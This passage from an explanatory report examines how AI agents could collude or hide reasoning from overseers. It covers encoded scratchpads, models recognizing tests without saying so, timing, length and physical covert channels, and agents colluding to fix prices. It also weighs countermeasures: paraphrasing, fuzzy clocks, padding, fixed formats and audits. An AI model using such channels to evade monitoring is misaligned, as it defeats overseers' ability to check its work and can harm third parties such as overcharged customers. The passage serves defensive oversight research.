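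Under ordinary conditions, the models couldn't send even short messages without a monitor noticing. They could do it when they had an unmonitored scratchpad and could agree on an encoding scheme first. The researchers tested encoded reasoning with a simple problem in which the model has to keep track of a changing state. The models showed some ability to encode their reasoning, both with schemes they were given and with their own, but they could rarely disguise it as work on another task.

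These results support Roger's finding, because models that struggle to hide reasoning on request are unlikely to hide much of it by accident. But the two kinds of test can give different results, since training might produce a code that the model can't use on request, and a model that can encode its reasoning might never have a reason to. The results are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because GPT-5.6 Sol agents have since learned to get short messages past a monitor through practice alone.

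### Reasoning that never becomes text

Models can also use information without writing it down in any form. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 hints about the answers to test questions, then checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the models often followed hints that pointed to wrong answers but frequently didn't mention them. This is consistent with the earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose early checkpoint showed little sign of a code, because rewording a scratchpad can't reveal a hint that the scratchpad never contained.

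For Mythos Preview, some evidence comes from the model's internal activity, which Anthropic used a tool to translate into short descriptions. In 6.5 percent of turns in a safety audit, the descriptions suggested that the model recognized a test while its text gave no sign of this (*Section 4b*). The text showed such awareness in only about 1 percent of turns. The tool can invent details, so the 6.5 percent figure is uncertain.

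Overseers expect this problem to grow. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight could deteriorate. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its scratchpad. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If so, developers can't avoid this ability just by changing how they do reinforcement learning.

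This trend also makes the paraphrasing test easier to pass, because a model that can solve a problem without its scratchpad will score the same however the scratchpad is changed. The test therefore needs the model's score with an empty scratchpad as a control. Mythos Preview lost 70 points without its reasoning, so the text clearly mattered on that benchmark. If a future model lost only 5 points, a perfect result on the paraphrasing test would provide almost no evidence about how it reached its answers.

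### How much can a model do between words?

How much a model can reason without text depends partly on its design. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and then picks a token. It can reuse internal values it computed for earlier tokens, but each layer uses only values from the layers below, so a chain of internal steps can't be longer than the stack. To build a longer chain, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back, and a paraphraser can reword that text in between.

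Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through text of the kind the model learned in pretraining. For a standard model they estimate this depth as roughly

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values the model keeps for each token and *S* is the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add *n* numbers in about log₂ *n* steps by adding them in pairs. With 100 layers, 8,192 values and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100.

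Some newer designs remove the limit. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of turning it into a word. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth in the example by 1,000, to 8.6 million. Rewriting any text the model also produced would not change that internal state. A looped model, which runs its layers several times before each token, is a milder case, with two passes doubling the depth.

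OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be an early example. Its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and some reports suggest that it uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but they consider it unclear why its reasoning became harder to monitor.

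Depth measures opportunity, and a low figure doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. By design, the figure doesn't change if reinforcement learning turns the scratchpad into gibberish or a code. A paraphrasing test can catch some of those cases, so a developer has reason to report both depth and the test's results.

As long as agents write to each other in ordinary text, Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of the whole group as no greater than that of one model. If the agents exchange internal states instead, the chain of computation can run through all of them, and an overseer has no message to reword. The overseer could in principle add random noise to those states, but wouldn't know which part of them was the honest content.

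Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with little hidden depth might learn to write in a secret code by imitating the outputs of a deeper model, even if it couldn't have developed the code itself. They want companies to disclose when they train on such outputs. The imitating model would still have to write the code in its scratchpad, where a paraphrasing test might detect it.

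## Noise in deployed computer systems

A paraphraser changes the words of a message but not its arrival time, and it may leave the length much the same. Timing and length can both carry information. If an agent can reply at any point within a minute and its partner can measure the arrival time to the second, the timing can carry up to 5.9 bits (log₂ 60). A summary of 50 to 150 words can have 101 different lengths, so its length can carry up to another 6.7 bits (log₂ 101).

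Security researchers were trying to obscure signals like these decades before AI agents exchanged messages. One method delays each output by a random amount of time. Another pads the output with meaningless data, so its length reveals less about its content. A third makes the receiver's clock coarser, because a program that can measure time only in whole seconds has trouble reading a signal encoded in millisecond differences.

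### Fuzzy time

Around 1990, Digital Equipment Corporation was developing a security kernel for its VAX computers. The kernel let several virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer, share one physical machine while keeping secret data from programs with lower clearance. But the processors still shared one connection to memory. When a program with access to secret data used that connection heavily, a program without access could detect its own work slowing. Wei-Ming Hu, an engineer at Digital, reported that two cooperating programs could pass more than 1,000 bits per second this way.

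Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes the threat as a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but secretly serves someone else. This case closely resembles hidden coordination because the sender and receiver work together.

Hu's defense, fuzzy time, made every clock available to a program noisy. The kernel held back any event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer signal or the arrival of data, until the next tick of a clock with random intervals. The ticks came 20 milliseconds apart on average, so the receiver got about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender couldn't tell when the receiver's readings began and ended, and had to signal even more slowly.

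A sender might compensate by using many levels of load instead of two, but the number of bits per reading grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. To restore 1,000 bits per second from 50 readings per second, each reading would have to carry 20 bits, which takes more than a million distinguishable levels. Hu found that the randomness made most such schemes impractical.

Digital's engineers built a sender and a receiver, ran them on the real system and measured less than 10 bits per second. Fuzzy time had therefore slowed their channel at least a hundredfold, and it used about 5 to 6 percent of processor time on standard benchmarks. At 10 bits per second, a 128-bit key takes 13 seconds to send instead of about an eighth of a second at the original rate, and a megabyte takes nine days instead of about two hours.

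Gray points out that the measurement gives only a lower limit on the channel's capacity, because a cleverer pair of programs might exceed 10 bits per second. Neither he nor Hu could calculate the capacity itself. Trostle (1993) modeled a system with the same average interval and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

The benchmark also did not measure some of the drawbacks. Every disk request and reply had to wait for a tick, but nobody had analyzed the effect on response times. Programs could read the time of day only to the nearest tenth of a second, which could rule out real-time control. The kernel also needed more than 1,400 random bits per second, and its designers accepted a weaker random number generator to get them. Anyone who could predict the ticks would avoid much of the noise. Digital later cancelled the project, so the evidence comes from development and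 testing, although the kernel's developers did their daily work on it.

### The network pump

Kang and Moskowitz, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, worked on the same problem between networked computers. When a low-security computer sends data to a high-security one, the high-security computer has to acknowledge each message so the sender knows whether to resend it. The timing of these acknowledgments can leak secrets to the low-security computer.

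The pump, a device described in 1993, sits between a sender and a high-security computer that receives its messages. It stores each incoming message and sends its own acknowledgment after a random delay. The average delay follows the high-security computer's recent speed, so the sender still slows down when the receiver falls behind. This leaves a weak channel, because the high-security computer can still influence the average. An overseer could use a similar device where one agent only has to confirm that it received another's work, but it wouldn't help with replies that need to contain information.

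### Blurred clocks in browsers

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. A malicious web page could use it to read data elsewhere in the computer's memory by measuring tiny differences in timing. This is eavesdropping, since the owner of the data isn't trying to send anything.

Browser makers responded by giving web pages a coarser clock. Firefox increased its clock's steps from 5 microseconds to 20, and Chrome added random variation as well. These changes made it harder for web developers to measure how fast their own pages ran. The browsers also disabled a memory-sharing feature that pages could use to build a much finer clock. Other substitute clocks are harder to remove. For instance, a page can schedule video subtitles to the millisecond and tell the time by checking which one is showing.

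Google engineers showed in 2021 how much a coarse clock slows a Spectre attack. One version of their attack read about 8 kilobytes per second using a clock with 5-microsecond steps. Another worked with steps of a millisecond or more but read 60 bytes per second, a reduction of more than 99 percent. The slower version could still read a 128-bit key, which is 16 bytes long, in under a second.

Browsers now also keep data from different sites in separate processes, so a malicious page cannot reach most of the secrets. Resampling from a model that was never given the secret protects data in the same way. Each separate process uses extra memory.

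### Padding chatbot replies

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each word or piece of a word as soon as they generate it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so an eavesdropper on the network can see the size and arrival time of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this information was enough to identify the subject of a conversation. They collected traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated questions.

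For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a measure that reaches 100 when it finds every target conversation without a false alarm. Blind guessing would score about 50. The researchers then tried several defenses on GPT-4o mini, which turned out to be unusually hard to protect:

| Defense | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
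| Inserting decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding removed only about a tenth of the eavesdropper's advantage over guessing. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that the remaining advantage came from timing, which padding doesn't alter, and from size patterns that persist over a whole reply. Decoy packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five or more, which involves no randomness, worked much better on most other models.

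OpenAI and Microsoft adopted random padding after the researchers warned them, and Cloudflare had done so earlier in response to a related attack. The researchers think padding probably keeps the attack from being a practical risk for now, but their classifiers kept improving as they collected more data, so an eavesdropper with more data could infer more from the same padded traffic.

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) allows a direct comparison between random and fixed padding. It covers services that speed up replies by guessing several tokens at once, which makes packet sizes reveal how many guesses were right. The eavesdropper had 20 recordings for each prompt. These are the results for one of the guessing methods:

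| Padding | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1× |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 90.4% | 1.9× |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 75.6% | 2.8× |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 48% | 4.6× |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 27.2% | 8.2× |
| Every packet filled to 1,024 bytes | 2% | up to 230× |

Fixed padding almost eliminated the leak but enormously increased the amount of data, though a smaller fixed size would add less if every packet fitted into it. Against another guessing method, random padding was nearly as effective. Padding of up to 48 bytes cut accuracy from 65.6 to 3.6 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for fixed padding, and needed only five times the data.

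### Why repetition undoes noise

Suppose a sender signals "one" by waiting an extra 10 milliseconds, and the overseer adds an independent random delay to every message, with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. From one message, the receiver can tell a one from a zero only about 52 percent of the time. If the sender repeats the signal *n* times, however, the receiver can take the average, and the standard deviation of the average is

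100 / √*n* milliseconds

because delays that are too long tend to cancel delays that are too short. After 1,600 repetitions it is 2.5 milliseconds, a quarter of the difference between the two signals, and the receiver is right about 98 percent of the time. The average added delay doesn't confuse the receiver, which can simply subtract it.

The number of times a sender must repeat a hidden timing signal grows with the square of the noise, so if the overseer doubles the random delay, the sender needs four times as many repetitions. But the sender can cancel this effect by doubling its own pause, for example from 10 to 20 milliseconds, while the added random delay still slows honest messages.

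### Fixed schedules

Averaging doesn't help the receiver if the sender's choice doesn't affect what the receiver sees. Gray proposed giving each processor a fixed time slice on the shared connection, even when it has nothing to send. One program's workload then doesn't affect another's speed, so the capacity of that channel is exactly zero, which fuzzy time couldn't guarantee.

The drawback of fixed slices is that, with four processors, each can use at most a quarter of the connection even when the other three are idle. Gray therefore suggested switching at random between fixed slices and ordinary competition. In his example, the channel has a capacity of about 660 bits per second under ordinary competition, and this falls almost in proportion to the share of time spent competing. At 10 percent, the channel carries about 66 bits per second, and a single busy processor can use 32.5 percent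 of the connection. With fixed slices all the time, the channel closes and the processor gets 25 percent. An overseer who already uses fixed slices 90 percent of the time would therefore give up only another 7.5 percentage points of the connection to close the channel.

Adding noise to clocks, as fuzzy time does, slows every channel that depends on them, including ones nobody has found, whereas fixed time slices close only the channel they were designed for. An overseer who knows the channel should usually remove it or fix its schedule, and add noise as a precaution against others.

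### From eavesdroppers to colluding agents

The results on browsers and chatbots don't transfer directly to colluding agents. Random padding confuses an eavesdropper because encryption hides which bytes are padding. A colluding receiver gets the decrypted message, so it can see the padding and ignore it. To disguise the message's length from that receiver, the overseer has to change the message itself, for example by reducing it to a standard form with a fixed number of fields.

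The senders also differ. A chatbot reveals a topic through its packet sizes unintentionally, but a colluding agent can exaggerate or repeat its signal. Defenses that only partly stop an eavesdropper would therefore probably do worse against two cooperating agents with time to practice. Fuzzy time is a better guide because Digital's engineers tested it with a cooperating sender and receiver.

Overseers of agents can delay messages more freely than chatbot companies can, because an agent waiting for a report can often wait another minute, while a person watching a reply appear wants each word immediately. The overseer could deliver all messages at the start of each minute in a fixed order, which would remove any signal in the exact second of sending. A sender could still signal by missing a delivery, so the overseer would also have to send a standard message whenever an agent has nothing to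 report.

The overseer could also take away the receiver's clock. A language model usually learns the time only from its software, so removing timestamps may be enough for an agent that just reads and writes text. An agent that can run programs has many other ways to measure time, as web pages do.

### Channels outside the text

Agents that can run programs may be able to coordinate without sending messages. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents in separate virtual machines had exchanged information without a network link or shared file when researchers asked them to. A Chinese account of the tests, 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), adds that in most of them the researchers had named the channel or supplied the code, and that most of the channels were slow. The tests therefore show what the agents can do with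 help, but are not evidence that they would coordinate unprompted.

Perturbing text would have made no difference here, because the information never passed through a message, so the defense has to act on the machines. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) considered bringing fuzzy time to cloud computers, where virtual machines belonging to different customers share hardware. Blurring every clock is harder there because the processors give programs direct access to a very precise counter. The alternative is to put agents that must not communicate on separate physical machines, but this leaves more hardware idle.

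*When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which two unconnected computers up to 40 centimeters apart communicated through heat at one to eight bits per hour. At the top rate, sending a 128-bit key would take 16 hours, and sending a yes-or-no answer would take less than eight minutes. Moving the computers farther apart would stop this particular signal.

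## What perturbation costs in working agent teams

Fuzzy time slowed a computer's programs without changing their results, but rewriting the messages of agents that work together can change what they build, because they act on what they read. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report an experiment that measured the damage in ChatDev, a system in which language models take roles such as programmer and tester and develop software by writing to one another.

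### Five programs, with and without paraphrasing

The agents tried to build five small programs, including a maze generator, a painting program and the number puzzle 2048. They made ten attempts at each with their messages unaltered, ten with a paraphraser that saw only the message, and ten with a paraphraser that also saw the context. The three numbers in each cell are for unaltered messages, context-free paraphrasing and context-aware paraphrasing, in that order:

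| Program | Passes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeGenerator | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 5 |
| Painter | 7, 0, 1 | 1, 4, 0 | 2, 6, 9 |
| 2048 | 2, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 5 | 5, 6, 5 |
| WordExpand | 4, 1, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 5, 4 |
| Poker | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 0 | 3, 10, 10 |
| Total | 15, 4, 3 | 19, 16, 14 | 16, 30, 33 |

The pass rate fell from 30 percent without paraphrasing to 8 percent with the context-free paraphraser and 6 percent with the context-aware one. On average, the agents therefore needed 12.5 and 16.7 attempts per working program, respectively, up from 3.3. Even if the paraphraser were free, each working program would have cost about four or five times as much.

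The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. If paraphrasing made no difference, a gap as large as 15 passes versus 4 would arise only about 1 percent of the time. But that calculation treats the 50 attempts as independent, and they cover only five programs. Painter accounts for 7 of the 11 passes lost under context-free paraphrasing. On the other four programs, passes fell from 8 to 4, which could easily be chance. The difference between 4 passes and 3 is too small to show whether seeing the context matters. The results table doesn't include the criteria separating a partial success from a failure, or the names of the models that wrote and paraphrased the messages.

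The experiment dates from 2024, and today's agents complete far larger software projects. A stronger paraphraser should alter fewer details, and a stronger programming agent should more often notice when an instruction makes no sense. But if a team rarely fails without paraphrasing, paraphrasing errors could lower its success rate by more. The closest newer figure comes from a different task, in which 2 to 8 percent of paraphrased reasoning samples failed GPT-5.1's check of logical equivalence. That error rate may be tolerable for a single text, but a software project may need hundreds of messages to keep their meaning.

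ChatDev's table shows how much paraphrasing reduced task success, but not how much hidden information it removed, because payload recovery wasn't measured. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that some covert channels remain in what the agents choose to say, such as whether a programmer proposes a color menu or a sound menu first. Some of the same researchers had found little entropy in such choices in ChatDev's messages, probably because the task left few of them open. Paraphrasing may therefore have removed most of this team's hidden capacity, but the team also lost most of its working programs.

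They conclude that simple paraphrasing doesn't offer an acceptable trade-off in realistic settings. The evidence supports this for the 2024 version of ChatDev, but five small programs are too few to establish it for agent teams in general.

### How a rewrite disrupts a team

Motwani and colleagues call one cause of such losses history divergence. Suppose a designer lists three screen layouts and recommends the second, and the paraphraser reorders the list. The programmer builds the wrong layout, and each agent's record of the conversation appears to show that agent was right. If the designer later asks for "the second layout, but wider", the misunderstanding gets worse. The overseer could keep the records consistent by showing the sender each rewritten message, but this would also show an adaptive sender which signals survive.

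A paraphraser that changes meaning also needs detailed information about the task. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent that orders its work according to events the overseer can't see. It might ask a tester to check the login page before the payment page because the payment service is down. An overseer who doesn't know this can't tell whether the sequence is a hidden signal or a sensible choice, and reversing it would waste the tester's time.

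Errors also accumulate when agents pass information along a chain. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and answered the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers per rewrite.

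Careful paraphrasing is milder than changing the style, so it should reduce a team's performance less. An overseer can also shorten the chain by letting every agent read the original requirements. The requirements must then come from a trusted source, or a colluding agent could hide a payload in them that is never paraphrased.

Checking the rewrites is also uncertain. In one story from *Say It Another Way* (2025), a study of paraphrased test questions for language models, a paraphrase changed "seemed exasperated" to "looked irritated". One reviewer accepted the new version and another rejected it as unrealistic. The share of paraphrases that failed a check on meaning ranged from zero to large, depending on the condition. An overseer therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on one kind of text will hold for another.

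### Costs by type of content

Plans and explanations usually tolerate rewriting because they contain some redundancy. "Build the menu before the game screen" and "start with the menu, then do the game screen" lead to the same program. Other content depends on exact details, and an overseer can often remove the sender's choices more safely without a paraphraser:

| Content | What a rewrite can break | Another way to remove choice |
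|---|---|---|
| Plans and explanations | Order, emphasis, degree of certainty | A short list of standard instructions |
| Code | Names that other files use, or what the program does | Automatic formatting, followed by tests |
| Numbers | Value, unit or precision | A fixed unit and number of digits |
| Proofs | A condition that a later step needs | A formal version and a proof checker |
| Quotations | The exact words | A program that copies them from the source |
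| Tool calls (commands to other software) | Field names and values the software expects | A template with a list of allowed values |

Paraphrasing can break code. If one agent defines a function called "draw_maze" and a paraphraser renames it in only one of the two messages that use it, the program will crash. The overseer can use ordinary programming tools instead. A formatter standardizes spacing and layout, and other tools delete comments and rename variables consistently across all the files. These tools remove many places to hide a payload and should leave the program's behavior unchanged, which tests can confirm. But an agent could still hide information in its choice between two equally good algorithms, and deleting comments makes the code harder for people to follow.

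ChatDev's agents exchange code as well as instructions, and the results don't distinguish damage to the code from damage to the instructions. If the paraphraser rewrote code, exempting code might have avoided much of the loss, but it would have left any message hidden there intact. A natural next experiment would be to standardize the code and paraphrase only the discussion.

Numbers are easier to standardize. If a task needs a measurement to one decimal place, rounding 12.4837 to 12.5 removes three digits, which could have carried up to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The receiver loses only precision it doesn't need, whereas random noise could make the number wrong.

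### Standard forms instead of free text

An overseer can apply the same idea to whole messages. Suppose a status report must give one of three states (done, blocked or failed), one of five levels of urgency and one of four next steps. The form allows 60 combinations, so it can carry at most 5.9 bits. By comparison, the ordinary answers that Roger and Greenblatt measured contained hundreds of bits of entropy. If trusted software fills in the state and the urgency from test results, the sender controls only the next step, which carries at most 2 bits.

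The simplest form allows only one output. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend that a model refuse every forbidden request with the same fixed symbol, since varied refusals could hide information in their wording. This loses no useful content, because a refusal has little else to convey. A model can still signal one bit by choosing whether to refuse, so the overseer also has to check that refusals fit the requests.

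In a more complex example, travel planning, Abdelnabi and colleagues placed three filters, which they call firewalls, between a personal assistant and outside agents. The first turns free-form requests into a fixed format for the task, the second withholds personal data the task doesn't need, and the third checks each proposed action. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, leaks of private data fell from 70 percent to under 2 percent, and the success rate of attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45 percent to zero, while the assistant could still complete complicated plans. The test involved hostile outsiders rather than two agents trying to communicate with each other, so it is better evidence that a team can work through fixed formats than that the formats stop collusion.

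The main drawback of a form is that it has no place for anything its designer didn't foresee. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider free-form communication essential to agents' ability to handle new kinds of task. An "other" field would restore some flexibility. If agents used it in 5 percent of messages, the overseer would have 50 free texts to paraphrase or inspect in every 1,000 messages, instead of 1,000. An agent that used the field much more often than the others would also stand out.

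Existing agent protocols don't impose such limits. The Model Context Protocol standardizes how agents connect to tools, and Agent2Agent standardizes how they find one another and delegate work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that both specify how messages travel and how agents list their capabilities, but neither includes a way to detect collusion. Agents can send free text through either protocol, so the overseer has to add any restrictions on message format.

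### The price of protecting 1,000 messages

A worked example can compare the cost of paraphrasing every message, resampling only high-risk decisions and closely auditing 5 percent of messages. The prices, speeds and error rates are assumptions for late 2026, rounded for easy arithmetic, and not any company's published figures:

- Each message is 300 tokens long, or about 1,200 characters.
- The strong model that writes it costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. It reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000, including its reasoning, at 50 tokens per second.
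- A small trusted paraphraser costs a tenth as much per token. It reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300, with one second to start and then 100 tokens per second.
- Twenty of the 1,000 messages contain high-risk decisions, such as making a payment or deleting data.

Each message then costs 15 cents and takes 40 seconds to write. The whole project costs $150 and takes about 11 hours if the agents take turns.

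| Defense | Added model cost | Added delay | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase all 1,000 messages | $1.75 | 67 minutes | 10 altered messages, if 1% go wrong |
| Resample 20 decisions | $3 | 13 minutes | 1 worse decision, if 5% are worse |
| Audit 50 messages by replay | $345 | None | 0.5 false alarms, if the rate is 1% |

Paraphrasing adds only about 1 percent to the cost of the models and 10 percent to the time. If ten agents work in parallel and the longest chain is 100 messages, the added delay falls to about 7 minutes. Few companies would decide against paraphrasing because of the added expense or delay.

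Errors are a larger cost. Dineen and colleagues' paraphraser altered facts even in one-sentence summaries, so an error rate of 1 percent isn't especially pessimistic. At that rate, the chance that all 1,000 messages arrive intact is practically zero. Raising it to 90 percent would require fewer than one error in about 9,500 rewrites. If each altered message forces the team to redo ten messages, the rework costs $15, more than eight times as much as the paraphrasing. Context-free paraphrasing would raise the average cost of a successful project from $500 to about $1,900, based on ChatDev's pass rates with and without it.

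Resampling the 20 decisions leaves the other 980 messages unaltered. A trusted model of similar strength makes each decision from evidence the overseer has selected. Colluders can still exchange information, but that information can't influence the decisions unless it also gets into the evidence. This is a good tradeoff when agents can cause the harm only through a few recognizable actions. It wouldn't stop an agent from gradually leaking a secret to an outsider through routine messages, and it won't work if the overseer doesn't recognize which decisions are dangerous.

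The audit is expensive because it uses Denamganaï's replay test, which needed about 46 model replies per message. Having a strong model read each sampled message once would cost about $7.50, but monitors that read only the messages did badly in the same experiment. If the overseer audited one project in ten at random, the average cost would fall to $34.50 per project, but the expected number of detections would also fall tenfold.

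Auditing messages after delivery doesn't delay or alter them, but it also doesn't stop a payload from arriving and may miss it altogether. An overseer who instead holds messages until the audit is complete loses the speed advantage, and Motwani and colleagues warn that false alarms can then disrupt the whole network.

### When the writer is stronger than the paraphraser

Paraphrasing is cheap in this example because the paraphraser is much smaller than the model whose outputs it rewrites. Using the strong model instead, at ten times the price, would raise the cost of paraphrasing to $17.50 per project, still less than 12 percent of the total. An overseer with a trustworthy strong model should therefore usually use it, since avoiding a few errors would cover the extra cost.

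The overseer often trusts only the weaker model, which then has to rewrite work it may not fully understand. If the model can't rewrite 5 percent of the messages and a person spends ten minutes on each of those, the team needs more than eight hours of human work per project. Letting those messages through unchanged saves this time, but an adaptive sender could then hide its payload in messages that are hard to rewrite. The overseer would at least need to record how often each sender produces such messages.

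A second trusted model could also compare every rewrite with the original. That roughly doubles the small overhead of paraphrasing and should catch obvious changes to names and numbers, but it won't help much with an argument that neither model understands. The original sender would understand it, but asking the sender to approve each rewrite lets it pass information through its approvals and rejections. It could also reject rewrites until one preserved the hidden message.

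The overseer could also ask strong agents to write more simply. Simpler messages are easier to paraphrase and inspect, but a difficult design or proof may then take many more words to explain, and every extra sentence gives an agent another place to hide something. For such work, running the code or checking the proof may be safer than rewriting the explanation.

### Who pays

The company that runs the agents pays for the models and bears the delays and failed projects, but much of the benefit goes to others because hidden coordination can harm people outside the team. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compare security in shared agent networks to a public good, which companies tend to underfund because each pays the full cost of its precautions and receives only part of the benefit.

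A company can lose money by preventing its agents from colluding. If three sellers' agents secretly coordinate to keep prices high, customers pay more and all three sellers profit. No seller has a financial reason to buy a paraphraser, apart from the risk of a penalty. A seller that installs one anyway can disrupt messages to and from its own agents, but not messages between the other two sellers' agents.

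Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear when several companies are involved. If a paraphraser changes "do not pay before Friday" to "pay before Friday", the sender's operator can blame the paraphraser, and the receiver's operator can say that its agent followed the message it received. Keeping both versions of the message would settle who caused this error, but it means storing more confidential text in a log that needs protection from the agents themselves.

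Companies may prefer the cheapest measure, telling agents not to signal, but Motwani and colleagues note that this works only if the agents follow the instruction. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that in a simulated market by Syrnikov and colleagues, written prohibitions had no measurable effect on collusion, while rules that software enforced with penalties reduced it. They suggest that regulators set security standards for agent teams in safety-critical fields and hold companies responsible for insecure systems. That would move more of the cost of collusion to the companies able to prevent it, although they might pass some of it on to customers through higher prices or slower service.
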